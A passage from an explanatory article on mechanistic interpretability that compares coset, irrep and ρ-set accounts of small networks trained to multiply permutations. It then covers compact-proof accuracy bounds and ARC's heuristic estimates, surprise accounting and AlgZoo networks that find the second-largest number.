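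The coset account also has gaps. Wu and colleagues point out that many choices of values cancel in the right cases, but some of them work badly. If the value 2 in the table were 3.99 and the −2 below it were −3.99, the neuron would still give zero whenever it should, but it would hardly distinguish place 1 from place 2. The output weights only have to be lower on one set of candidates than on the others, which leaves them mostly undetermined. Wu and colleagues proved that stricter conditions on the weights would guarantee perfect accuracy, but trained networks don't match those conditions closely.

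Stander and colleagues also don't mention the output bias, which Wu and colleagues found to be large. In networks trained without a bias there, the same term appeared in the output weights.

Finally, the coset account does not explain why each neuron uses only one irrep. Adding 1 to every left value in the table and subtracting 1 from every right value would leave every sum unchanged, and both sets of values would still be constant on cosets. But each set would then mix the 4 × 4 irrep with a constant, which doesn't happen in trained neurons. Stander and colleagues say they have no explanation for why it doesn't.

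### Interventions, and the same interventions on a clock

Stander and colleagues thought that observation alone could not settle the matter, so they altered their 128 networks to test predictions of the coset account. Swapping the two input tables should destroy performance, because one stores right cosets and the other left cosets. Reversing the signs of both tables should do no harm, because sums of zero stay zero, but reversing only one should stop the values from cancelling. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should improve performance, because each neuron could then do what previously took two. Noise that pushes neurons upwards should do more damage than noise that pushes them downwards, because it makes inactive neurons fire.

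All of these predictions came true. Wu and colleagues then made the same changes to 128 networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the only subgroups of the integers modulo 53 are zero alone and the whole group, so these networks cannot be using the coset procedure.

| Change | Permutations: accuracy | Permutations: loss | Modulo 53: accuracy | Modulo 53: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
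| None | 99.99% | 0.000002 | 99.55% | 0.071 |
| Exchange the input tables | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 0.000002 | 99.69% | 0.066 |
| Reverse the left sign | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Reverse the right sign | 0% | 22.36 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Absolute value instead of ReLU | 100% | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Noise with average 0 | 97.8% | 0.0017 | 76.90% | 0.83 |
| Noise with average 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
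| Noise with average −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.78 |

The effects differ in size, partly because Wu and colleagues trained their networks for less time, but the main contrasts are in the same direction.

Splitting ReLU(t) into t/2 + |t|/2, as in the analysis of modular addition, explains two of the results. If the t/2 terms cancel across the neurons, only |t| matters, and it stays the same when both signs change. Replacing ReLU with |t| then roughly doubles every logit. In a very confident network, doubling the correct answer's logit margin approximately squares the loss. Squaring 0.000002 gives 4 × 10⁻¹², and the measured loss was about a tenth of that.

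The absolute-value result also fits the irrep account, although Stander and colleagues had counted it as something that account doesn't predict. The t/2 halves consist entirely of entries of ρ(x) and ρ(y), and Chughtai and colleagues had already found that deleting those components does not change the loss.

These interventions mostly test properties that the permutation networks share with networks using a different algorithm, so passing them is weak evidence for the coset explanation. A failure would have been informative, because if reversing one sign had not hurt performance, for example, the neuron in the worked example could not have been typical.

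The repetition is not evidence against cosets in the permutation networks. It does not affect the direct measurements of how constant the values are, and Wu and colleagues found both coset values and single irreps in every permutation network they examined. A defender of cosets could also cite the theory that modular addition networks use approximate cosets, although this claim is looser than the one the interventions were meant to test.

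The result also doesn't show that interventions in general are uninformative. An experimenter could replace a neuron's value for x with its value for another permutation in the same coset, as in causal scrubbing. The coset account predicts no change, and a clock with 53 hours allows no such swap. But this would mainly confirm what the measurements already show. Testing the more doubtful part of the account, how the neurons combine, would require a prediction about the output weights and bias, which the account doesn't specify.

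### What theories of training support

Theories of training offer separate support here, as they do for modular addition. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that use squaring instead of ReLU, and asks which weights of a given total size give the right answer the largest lead over the other answers. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, those weights must match what Chughtai and colleagues observed.

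He and colleagues proved that each neuron settles on a single irrep, and they also proved how its coefficients are related. A lookup table built from the 4 × 4 irrep has 16 coefficients, one for each matrix entry. In their theorem, training reduces this grid to rank one, which makes it the product of a column and a row of four numbers each. The output table's coefficient matrix also becomes proportional to the matrix product of the two input tables' coefficient matrices. The coset account gives no such definite relation between input and output weights, and Wu and colleagues measured this one in trained ReLU networks. Besides squaring and training on the full multiplication table, the theorem assumes a simplified loss that stays close to the real one only for a limited time.

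*Sequential Group Composition* supports the later steps of the irrep account. It proves that networks with polynomial activations and very small starting weights learn one irrep at a time. If enough neurons are devoted to an irrep and remain so, they do best by computing their output from the matrix of the product. Squaring makes this possible because st = ¼((s + t)² − (s − t)²) for any numbers s and t. The proof guarantees success for a 4 × 4 irrep with 768 neurons, six times as many as in the whole network of Chughtai and colleagues, though fewer may be enough.

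The theory also predicts that networks learn smaller irreps first, though the preference is slight when there are two inputs. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks consistently learned the sign irrep first but did not learn the others strictly in order of size. The theorem assumes that no two irreps tie for priority, but with the usual separate input for each permutation, the two 4 × 4 irreps tie, and so do the two 5 × 5 irreps.

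Neither of the 2026 theorems shows that cosets arise. When the coefficients have rank one, a left lookup value is a row of numbers times ρ(x) times a column. This value is constant on right cosets only if some permutation besides "do nothing" leaves the row unchanged. In the worked neuron, the row stands for place 1, and 24 permutations keep that place fixed. A squaring network does not obviously need such rows, because its formula can multiply any numbers. A ReLU network may need them, but theorems that replace ReLU with squaring cannot show whether it does.

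## Multiplying permutations: whether a more detailed explanation gives a tighter bound

Wu and colleagues trained the same kind of permutation network and found a pattern that links the irrep account to the coset account. They turned the coset account and their own into verifiers and compared the resulting accuracy bounds. In a first draft, *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), they wrote that their account unifies the earlier two, but in the published version they call it a step towards unifying them.

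### Five vectors in four dimensions

The 4 × 4 irrep from the previous section comes from shuffling five coordinates. Subtracting the average of the vector (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) from each of its coordinates gives b₁ = (4/5, −1/5, −1/5, −1/5, −1/5). The vector b₂ has its 4/5 in second place, and so on up to b₅. The coordinates of each vector add up to zero, so all five lie in a four-dimensional space. They have the same length, and any two form an angle of about 104 degrees. For three objects, the same construction gives the corners of the equilateral triangle.

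A permutation that moves the object in place 2 to place 5 turns b₂ into b₅. The matrices of the irrep therefore only reorder the five vectors. Wu and colleagues call a finite set of vectors with this property a ρ-set, where ρ is the irrep. They extracted others from the weights of networks trained on other groups, including the corners of a tetrahedron for permutations of four objects and the 12 corners of an icosahedron for the 60 even permutations of five objects.

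In their account, each neuron uses two vectors b and b′ from a ρ-set and a third vector a. A dot product, written with a dot, multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. Up to scale, the neuron's three lookup tables are

left value = b · ρ(x)a

right value = −a · ρ(y)b′

output weight = −b · ρ(z)b′

The neuron from the previous section has this form, with a = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), b = b₁ and b′ = b₅. Its left value is the entry of a for the place from which x moves an object to the front. Its right value is minus the entry of a for the place to which y moves the last object. The formula also fixes the output weight at −4/5 for the 24 candidates that move the last object to the front and at 1/5 for the other 96. The coset account required only that the weight be lower for the 24 than for the 96.

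### A circuit with two-sided symmetry

A complete circuit has one neuron for each choice of b and b′, which makes 5 × 5 = 25 neurons, and all of them share the same a. Trained networks often divide the work of one pair among several neurons, but the contributions add up to the same total for every pair. Together the neurons compute

f(z | x, y) = −Σ (b · ρ(z)b′) · ReLU(b · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)b′)

where the sum runs over all pairs b, b′.

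The next step is a change of variables. Let c = ρ(x⁻¹)b and c′ = ρ(y)b′, where x⁻¹ is the inverse of x. Since the matrices only reorder the ρ-set, c and c′ run through all its pairs exactly once, just as b and b′ do. The matrices are rotations and reflections, and moving such a matrix to the other side of a dot product turns it into its inverse. So b · ρ(x)a equals c · a, and b · ρ(z)b′ equals c · ρ(x⁻¹ ⋆ z ⋆ y⁻¹)c′. The formula becomes

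f(z | x, y) = −Σ (c · ρ(x⁻¹ ⋆ z ⋆ y⁻¹)c′) · ReLU(a · (c − c′))

The ReLU no longer contains the inputs, and the logit depends only on the combination w = x⁻¹ ⋆ z ⋆ y⁻¹, which is the do-nothing permutation exactly when z = x ⋆ y. Every input pair therefore produces the same 120 logits in a different order. Wu and colleagues call this property bi-equivariance because it holds for changes to either input.

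For the five vectors, the sum is short enough to work out by hand. The dot product c · ρ(w)c′ is 4/5 if w moves the place of c′ to the place of c, and −1/5 otherwise. If w(j) is the place to which w moves the object in place j, the logit is

f = ⅕ Σᵢⱼ ReLU(aᵢ − aⱼ) − Σⱼ ReLU(a_w(j) − aⱼ)

The first term is the same for every candidate, and with a = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4) it equals 8. The second is a penalty for each object that w moves to a place with a higher entry. The correct candidate has no penalty and scores 8. If w swaps the first two places, the penalty is 4 − 2 = 2 and the candidate scores 6. If w reverses the whole order, the penalty is 8 + 4 = 12 and the candidate scores −4. Any w other than "do nothing" must move at least one object to a place with a higher entry, so the correct candidate always scores highest, here by at least 2.

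Wu and colleagues proved that for this irrep no wrong candidate can score higher than the right one for any a, although two equal entries in a would allow ties. They have no such proof for irreps in general.

The vectors of the ρ-set also add up to zero, which explains why the t/2 halves of the ReLUs cancel in the permutation networks.

### What the new account adds to the old ones

A left value b · ρ(x)a is a weighted sum of entries of ρ(x), as Chughtai and colleagues observed. It is also constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed, because the 24 permutations that leave b₁ unchanged form a subgroup. Wu and colleagues also proved the converse, that a lookup table must have the ρ-set form if it uses a single irrep and is constant on the cosets of a subgroup.

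So for any single input table, the new account is equivalent to the two old observations combined. Neither observation implies the other. The trace of the 4 × 4 irrep uses only one irrep, but it isn't constant on cosets because it reaches its maximum only at "do nothing". Conversely, tables that are constant on the 15 cosets of one of the eight-element subgroups can mix four different irreps.

Neither team had described how the tables fit together. The left and right tables share the vector a, the output table follows from the other two, and every pair of vectors appears with equal weight. The change of variables depends on all three facts.

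*Sequential Group Composition* treats the ρ-set claim as essentially equivalent to a feature of its own construction, that each table's grid of coefficients has rank one, but this is true only in a loose sense. Rank one gives the form b · ρ(x)a, and any vector b belongs to some ρ-set, because the 120 permutations can turn it into at most 120 different vectors. But a complete circuit for a set of 120 vectors would need 14,400 neurons. The trained networks use much smaller sets, and rank one alone gives no reason to expect that.

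The size of the sets helps to explain which irreps networks learn. A circuit needs one neuron for each pair of vectors, so its size is the square of the ρ-set's:

| Irrep | Vectors in the smallest ρ-set | Neurons in a complete circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4, from shuffling coordinates | 5 | 25 |
| First 5 × 5 | 6 | 36 |
| 4 × 4, multiplied by the sign | 10 | 100 |
| Second 5 × 5 | 10 | 100 |
| 6 × 6 | 20 | 400 |

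The second 4 × 4 irrep needs ten vectors because odd permutations also reverse their direction, so the set has to contain both b and −b. This would explain why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned the first 4 × 4 irrep so much more often than the second. It also fits their finding that networks never learned the 6 × 6 irrep, since 400 neurons do not fit into a layer of 128. (Wu and colleagues list 12 vectors for the second 5 × 5 irrep, but the subgroup they name for it has 12 elements and therefore only 120/12 = 10 cosets.)

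Wu and colleagues report that ranking the irreps by ρ-set size gives the same order as ranking them by how often networks learn them. But the frequencies were already known, so this is an explanation after the fact, and it rests on a handful of irreps. Predicting the frequencies for a group that nobody had yet examined would be a stronger test.

### The verifier in four steps

The verifier receives the network's weights and an explanation that assigns each neuron an irrep, a ρ-set and the vectors a, b and b′. It then works as follows:

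1. It checks that the matrices really do permute the listed vectors, that a is the same throughout each circuit and that all pairs have equal weight. From the explanation it builds an idealised model, a network that follows the formulas exactly.
2. It finds the idealised model's margin, which is the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one. Because of the two-sided symmetry, running this model on a single input pair gives the margin for all 14,400.
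3. For each input pair, it limits the distance between the two networks. This is the amount by which the right answer's logit is lower in the real network, plus the most by which any wrong answer's logit could differ.
4. It counts the input pairs for which the margin exceeds the distance. Their share of all pairs is the accuracy bound.

For example, suppose there are two input pairs, and for each the idealised model gives the right answer a score of 10 and the best wrong answer a score of 4, a margin of 6.

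| Invented example | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of the idealised model | 6 | 6 |
| Right answer's logit is lower in the real network by | 1.5 | 3 |
| A wrong answer's logit could be higher by up to | 2.5 | 4 |
| Distance | 4 | 7 |
| Right answer's logit in the real network | 8.5 | 7 |
| Highest possible wrong logit | 6.5 | 8 |
| Counted as correct | yes | no |

The real network may well get the second pair right, since its best wrong answer might score only 4.2. But the verifier cannot rule out a score of 8, so it counts the pair as wrong. If these were the only two inputs, the bound would be 50 per cent.

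The third step has to avoid calculating all 120 logits for every pair, or it would be as slow as brute force. The verifier calculates the right answer's logit exactly and limits the others with an inequality:

change in a wrong logit ≤ ‖output error‖ · ‖activations‖ + ‖ideal output weights‖ · ‖activation error‖ + bias error

The double bars mean the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Each error is the difference between the real and the idealised network. For the output weights, the verifier takes the candidate with the greatest length.

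Brute force takes about 128 × 120³ ≈ 221 million multiplications for the whole task. The verifier's work scales with 128 × 120² ≈ 1.8 million, ignoring constant factors. Wu and colleagues also derived a version of the inequality that doesn't require going through the input pairs. It takes even less computation but gives a looser bound.

### Why a false explanation cannot raise the bound

The argument behind the fourth step holds for any idealised model, however it was obtained. If the margin exceeds the distance, the real network must be right on that pair. The verifier calculates both numbers itself, so the explanation only determines which idealised model the verifier uses.

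Suppose someone claims that all the neurons use the sign irrep. The resulting model gives the same score to all 60 candidates with the correct sign, so its margin is zero and so is the bound. A more plausible false explanation might produce a model that has a large margin but is too far from the real network to give a good bound. An explanation consisting only of the statement "the accuracy is 100 per cent" would be useless, because no step of the verifier uses it.

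This protection allows researchers to search for explanations in ways that would invalidate an ordinary statistical test. Wu and colleagues found the ρ-sets with a clustering program that they describe as fragile. For each network, they ran it several times and kept the explanation with the highest bound, which was still valid because the bound from every run was valid. As in the proofs for the largest of four numbers, the time spent on this search does not count towards the verifier's running time, and the argument ignores rounding errors.

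### The bounds for 100 networks

The team trained 100 networks with 128 neurons each, all on the same 40 per cent of the input pairs. Their average accuracy, measured by brute force, was 100 per cent to the nearest whole number. The average lower bound on accuracy was 0 per cent with the coset verifier and 50.4 per cent with the ρ-set verifier.

That average of 50.4 per cent combines two very different groups. The ρ-set bound was at least 95 per cent for 45 of the 100 networks and zero for nearly as many. The team inspected the networks and found that another 45 did not fit the ρ-set account. The average bound for the other 55 was 91.7 per cent. Since 55 × 91.7 is almost exactly 100 × 50.4, the networks that did not fit contributed practically nothing to the overall average. Ten networks fitted the account but had bounds below 95 per cent, and those bounds must have averaged between 54 and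 77 per cent.

The ρ-set verifier took 0.75 seconds on average and brute force took 2.20 seconds. The verifier was about three times faster, far less than the theoretical factor of 120, presumably because constant factors matter in a task this small. Its advantage should grow with larger groups.

The 91.7 per cent figure needs some care, because the team decided which networks fitted the account after seeing poor bounds. The main results of the draft excluded 38 per cent of the networks and reported an average of 82.3 per cent for the rest. The average over all networks was 51.0 per cent in the draft and 50.4 per cent in the published version, so the rise from 82.3 to 91.7 per cent came from excluding more networks, not from better bounds. The 50.4 per cent average does not depend on which networks are excluded, so it is the fairer measure of how well the account covers what training produces.

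An accuracy bound also scores each input pair only as a pass or a fail. With a margin of 6, distances of 0.1 and 5.9 both pass. Because the idealised margin is the same for every pair, the pairs tend to pass or fail together, which probably explains why so many bounds are close to 0 or 100 per cent.

Attempts to bound the loss show how much slack this can hide. If the right answer leads by at least M, the loss on that pair is at most ln(1 + 119/eᴹ). The first invented pair has a guaranteed lead of 6 − 4 = 2, so its loss is only guaranteed to be at most 2.84. Random guessing gives a loss of 4.79, and a trained network's actual loss is close to zero. Wu and colleagues tried two ways of adapting their proofs to bound the loss, but neither gave a meaningful bound.

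### The networks that did not fit

When the team examined the networks with poor bounds, they found two kinds of departure from the account.

In some networks the vector a differed from neuron to neuron. After the change of variables, the a for a given c and c′ then depends on x and y, so the inputs remain inside the ReLU and the symmetry fails. An explanation that lists the different vectors fails the verifier's first check, and one that lists a common vector gives an idealised model too far from the real network. These networks had higher losses and larger weights than the others, which suggests that training found a worse solution. Their vectors still all lay in a single plane, so they were not arbitrary.

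There is a theoretical reason to expect a common a. It gives every input pair the same margin, and Morwani, Edelman and colleagues had shown that the solution with the largest possible margin must have this property.

Other networks lacked neurons for some of the pairs b and b′. If the 25-neuron circuit lacked the neuron for b₁ and b₅, some wrong candidate would tie with the right one whenever that neuron should have fired, which is on 40 per cent of inputs. Another circuit, such as the one for the sign, could break the tie. The networks with missing pairs are still accurate, so they must compensate in some way that the account doesn't describe. Wu and colleagues suspect that the neurons present approximate the full sum, much as the neurons for modular addition approximate an integral.

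All 100 networks have both properties that the earlier teams observed, so measuring those properties again would not have revealed the problem. Jason Gross, one of the authors, told Daniel Filan in episode 40 of the AXRP podcast (2025) that he had had similar experiences. Whenever he could not shorten a proof any further, he said, he would find on reflection that he did not understand that part of the network.

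The team knew from the failed bounds where to look, but not what they would find. A researcher who already suspected that *a* varied could have measured it without a proof. The team found departures from the account in many of the networks with poor bounds, but it is still unclear whether some of the remaining failures come from the account or from the verifier.

Replacing weights with their idealised values would have been a less sensitive test. For every network that fit the explanation, the full idealised model had a lower loss than the original. As with modular addition, a lower loss does not show that the explanation matches the network.

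### Other groups

The team repeated the analysis on two more groups, again with 100 networks each:

| Group | Elements | Neurons | Networks that did not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutations of five objects | 120 | 128 | 45% |
| Permutations of four objects | 24 | 64 | 48% |
| Even permutations of five objects | 60 | 256 | 78% |

For both new groups, some networks had non-vacuous bounds. Missing pairs were much more common than before, and the team observed that pairs tend to be missing when the ρ-sets are large compared with the group. The tetrahedron has 4 vectors for a group of 24 elements, and the icosahedron has 12 for a group of 60, whereas 5 vectors are enough for the 120 permutations of five objects. For the even permutations, the team had doubled the number of neurons and reduced weight decay to try to get complete circuits, but this had little effect.

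The main results therefore come from a favourable case. Permutation groups have small ρ-sets because they are defined by permuting a few objects. Some groups, including clocks, also have irreps that need complex numbers. For these irreps, the coefficient grids have rank two or four instead of one, and Wu and colleagues only speculate that the networks use a complex version of the same circuit.

### Does detail make the bound tighter?

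*Interactions between crosscoder features* cites this work as showing that a more detailed explanation gives a tighter bound at constant proof length. The results fit that description, since the work of both verifiers grows with the number of neurons times the square of the group's size, while the average bound rose from 0 to 50.4 per cent. But these results come from comparing two verifiers, and a verifier's quality depends on more than the explanation behind it.

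The coset verifier replaces each input value with the average over its coset. For each neuron, it also uses a single output weight for all the candidates that the neuron does not count against. To find the margin, it assumes that the neurons for a given coset have the smallest total activation that occurs on any input where they should fire.

That last assumption is very pessimistic. In the 25-neuron circuit, the neuron for b₁ and b₅ is the only one for its coset. It outputs zero whenever the sum of its two input values is negative, even if x ⋆ y does not move the last object to the front. The smallest activation is therefore zero, as it is for the other 24 neurons. The coset verifier would calculate a margin of zero and a bound of 0 per cent, even though the circuit gets every pair right. In the trained networks the margins were above zero, but the limits on the distance were far larger.

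The coset-based bound is weak partly because the coset account has gaps, so a verifier based on it must allow for bad combinations of values that never occur. A better verifier that uses only cosets might still exist. Wu and colleagues concede that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary, and that turning an informal explanation into a proof is itself an informal step. They conclude that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, while a vacuous one is only weak evidence against it. They describe no separate verifier for the irrep account, so the experiment does not rank it against the coset account.

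In the post that accompanied *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues argue that a compact proof with a good bound requires and implies understanding. The coset result is compatible with this, because they do not claim that understanding guarantees such a proof. Stander and colleagues had discovered something true about every one of these networks, but the bound derived from it was zero.

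In the interview with Filan, Gross said that a proof has to explain both how the idealised weights produce the right answer and how the real network comes to be close to those weights. The argument from symmetry explains the first. He described the second as tedious matrix arithmetic, and said that the same techniques had worked for finding the largest of four numbers, modular addition and multiplying permutations.

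The second part can change the bound even when understanding stays the same. The inequality in the third step multiplies lengths, so it allows for all the errors pointing in the worst direction, as the proofs for the largest of four numbers do. If the output errors of two neurons are 0.1 and −0.1 and both activations are 3, the errors cancel exactly, but the product of the lengths is 0.14 × 4.24 ≈ 0.6. A better inequality would tighten the bounds for every explanation.

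Whether extra detail helps therefore depends on what the verifier can do with it. The shared vector a helped because it let the verifier run the idealised model once instead of 14,400 times. Naming the subgroup that leaves each b unchanged would also add detail, but it would change neither the margin nor the distance, so the bound would stay the same.

More specific claims can even lower the bound. Suppose a researcher noticed that the entries of a are roughly evenly spaced and added the claim that they are exactly evenly spaced to the explanation. The idealised model would then be further from the real weights. If the distance for the first invented pair grew from 4 to 6.5 while the margin stayed at 6, the verifier would no longer count that pair. The added claim would be worth making only if it saved enough computation to compensate. The shorter proofs for the largest of four numbers involved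 the same trade-off.

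## The second-largest number: estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. The Center (ARC), which supported the work on compact proofs, wants to deduce a best guess of a network's accuracy from its weights, instead of proving a minimum. It has since tried this on tiny networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence, the smallest of which has ten weights.

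### Assuming no structure by default

A proof has to allow for the worst case of every interaction between a network's parts, even those irrelevant to why the network works. In the proofs for the task of finding the largest of four numbers, these allowances compounded as the verifier multiplied several matrices in a row. To shrink them, a researcher would have to prove that the unexplained weights contain no pattern that makes the errors add up. It is very hard to prove that a pattern is absent. For instance, the digits of π look random, but when ARC wrote its post nobody could prove that a tenth of them are zeros.

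ARC instead assumes there is no structure until someone points some out. For example, if we treat the digits of π as random, our best guess for the share of zeros is 1/10, and we revise it if someone finds a pattern. ARC first called this kind of argument a heuristic explanation. It now uses the term "mechanistic estimate" for the number the argument produces.

Researchers often reason this way informally. Suppose a neuron in an image network detects curves and passes its signal to a later curve detector. Most researchers would accept the weights between the two as part of the explanation. A proof would also have to rule out a third neuron that cancels the signal, whereas ARC would ignore that possibility until somebody found one.

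But an estimate, unlike a verifier's bound, can be too high. In the largest-of-four network, for example, treating the unexplained weights as random would have understated their effect.

### An estimate for the largest number

Gabriel Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024) gives an estimate that can be compared with the proofs. His network has nearly the same design as the one that picks the largest of four numbers, but it picks the largest of ten different numbers from 1 to 64. Wu estimated its soft accuracy, the average probability it gives to the right answer.

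For each possible maximum, the estimator works out the distribution of the attention scores, converts the scores into shares of attention, combines these with the copying table to get the distribution of each logit, and calculates the probability of the right answer. It splits each distribution into ten equally likely bins, from lowest to highest, and stores the average of each bin. To combine two distributions, it usually assumes that they are independent. For example, with two bins instead of ten, if one quantity is 1 or 3 and another is 0 or 4, their sum is 1, 3, 5 or 7, and the estimator groups these values into two new bins with averages of 2 and 6.

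There are about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ possible inputs, and the calculation takes about three seconds. Its estimate was 0.99992, and the true value was 0.99990. For networks that pick the largest of ten numbers, the cubic proof gave an average bound of 0.914. The comparison is rough, because the proofs were for other networks and for ordinary accuracy, but the estimate is much closer to the truth.

However, the network is so accurate that a guess of exactly 1 would also have been off by only 0.0001. Wu's test on 100 copies of the network, each with random noise added to every weight, is more informative. The estimates for these copies were on average about 2.5 percentage points too high. Using more bins consistently lowered the estimate, so the coarse bins probably account for part of the excess. Wu measured the true values for these copies by running 10,000 random inputs through each. This sampling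 also takes little compute, so an estimate has to compete with it to be useful in practice.

### Surprise accounting

ARC also wanted a measure of how much an explanation explains. Its answer, surprise accounting, asks how surprising the network's behaviour still is once we have the explanation:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so correctly calling a fair coin toss carries one bit. The first term counts the bits for the explanation's assumptions and checks, and the second counts the bits of surprise that remain given the explanation.

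ARC's worked example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate gives TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate gives TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit has a top half and a bottom half that receive the same eight inputs. Each half has seven AND or OR gates, with NOT gates scattered among them, and a final OR gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, but it gives TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of inputs.

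Without an explanation, each of the 256 results could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits. An observer can then reduce it in three steps:

1. The last gate is an OR. Noticing this costs one bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate gives TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so each result now carries only log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits, or 106.25 for all 256.
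2. The NOT gates follow a pattern. At the eight inputs, a NOT gate in one half always faces a plain wire in the other. At the seven later pairs of wires, the halves match. Checking these 15 pairs costs 15 bits. The two halves therefore tend to disagree, and their final results have a correlation of −0.125 if the choice of AND and OR gates is random. This raises the chance of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125, which leaves 91.17 bits.
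3. Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. This costs seven more bits. Together with the NOT pattern, it means that the bottom half always gives the opposite of the top half. One of them is therefore always TRUE, and no surprise remains.

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
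| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The first term corresponds to the length of a proof and the second to the tightness of its bound. Both are in bits, so they can be added. With the compact proofs, there was no set way to weigh length against tightness, so nobody could say whether a short proof of a 70 per cent bound was better or worse than a long proof of a 95 per cent bound.

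The example also shows more exactly when detail helps. The pattern of NOT gates makes the estimate more accurate, but it takes 15 bits and saves only 15.08. It becomes valuable when the observer adds the pattern of AND and OR gates, because the two patterns together explain everything.

ARC decides when to stop looking for a better explanation by comparing the total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. Picking the best of 1,024 random candidates, for instance, amounts to ten bits of selection. If the total surprise is no larger than the amount of selection, ARC calls the network fully understood, because there is no reason to expect a better explanation. A lookup table can therefore be an adequate explanation of a network that has memorised unrelated facts.

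An accurate estimate can fail this test. Wu had not done the full count for his estimator, but he strongly suspected it would exceed the budget.

### Ten weights explained in 40 bits

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of small trained networks, with between 8 and 1,408 weights, for testing such explanations. ARC has spent the most time on the ones that find the position of the second-largest number. These are recurrent networks, which read a sequence one number at a time and use the same weights at every step. If h is the list of hidden activations and x is the next number, each step computes

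new h = ReLU( A·h + v·x )

A is a table of weights and v is a list of weights. After the last number, another table of weights turns h into one logit for each position. The inputs are random numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with average 0.

The smallest of the three networks that ARC describes in detail has two hidden neurons and ten weights. It reads two numbers and makes a mistake on about one in 13,000 sequences. The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one, and a version that ARC built by hand shows how the network finds it. After this version reads x and then y, its two neurons hold ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(x − y), and its logits are y − x for the first position and x − y for the second. For 5 and 3, the neurons hold 0 and 2 and the logits are −2 and 2, so the network picks the second position.

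The trained network has the same pattern of positive and negative weights, but their sizes are less regular. The plane of inputs (x, y) divides into six regions that meet at the origin. In each region, the second logit minus the first is a·x − b·y, where a and b are positive. In four of the regions, knowing which of a and b is larger is enough to show that the network is always right. The other two regions contain the line x = y, and there the network is right on nearly every input only if a and b are almost equal. In those regions, a and b agree to about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048.

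ARC deduced the error rate from this. In each of those two regions, the network gives wrong answers in a thin wedge, with an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian, between the line x = y and the line where its logits are equal. The inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre, and a full turn is 2π radians, so the two wedges contain about one input in 2π × 2,048 ≈ 13,000. This is very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of sequences to reach the same precision.

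The surprise comes to about 40 bits:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights, and whether each of the four entries in A is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which of a and b is larger in four regions | 4 |
| That a and b agree to one part in 2¹¹ in two regions | 22 |

Almost nothing remains unexplained after that. ARC thinks training plausibly supplied about 40 bits of selection, because it probably had to make a and b nearly equal in the two regions. On this basis, ARC considers the network fully understood. The weak point is the 40-bit estimate, since nobody measured how much selection the training involved.

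ARC admits that this analysis, which checked the regions one by one, was close to brute force. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so in a longer network the checks would soon take more bits than the weights contain.

### Thirty-two weights, and 432

The next network takes three numbers as input and has four hidden neurons, 32 weights and an accuracy of 98.5 per cent. ARC used approximate symmetries between the network's regions to reduce the number of checks, and produced two estimates that need different amounts of computation. The estimates are roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than it was with the first.

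The third network reads ten numbers with 16 hidden neurons. It has 432 weights and is 95.3 per cent accurate. Checking its regions is out of the question, so ARC looked for neurons with recognisable jobs and found five, which receive almost no input from the other eleven:

- Neuron 2 holds the largest number so far, not counting the latest one.
- Neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that maximum, or zero.
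- Neuron 7 holds the amount by which the largest number so far exceeds the latest one.
- Neuron 6 does the same as neuron 7, but ignores the number just before the latest.
- Neuron 1 also does the same, but ignores the number two places before the latest.

These descriptions are approximate, and they treat the maximum as zero if all the numbers are negative. If the descriptions held exactly, the sequence 3, 7, 5, 6 would give these activations:

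| After reading | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, neuron 7 shows that some earlier number exceeds the 6, and neuron 1 shows that no earlier number other than the 7 does. The 6 is therefore the second-largest number so far.

ARC extended the idea to all ten positions by hand-building a network that computes the maximum of the sequence with each number left out in turn. This network is 99 per cent accurate, but it has 22 hidden neurons, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's 16 neurons to any of them. The other eleven trained neurons are mostly too densely connected to interpret this way. ARC also had not worked out how the small errors in its descriptions build up. The hand-built network therefore shows one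 good way to do the task, but it does not explain why the trained network is right 95.3 per cent of the time rather than 90 or 99.

### Readers take up the challenge

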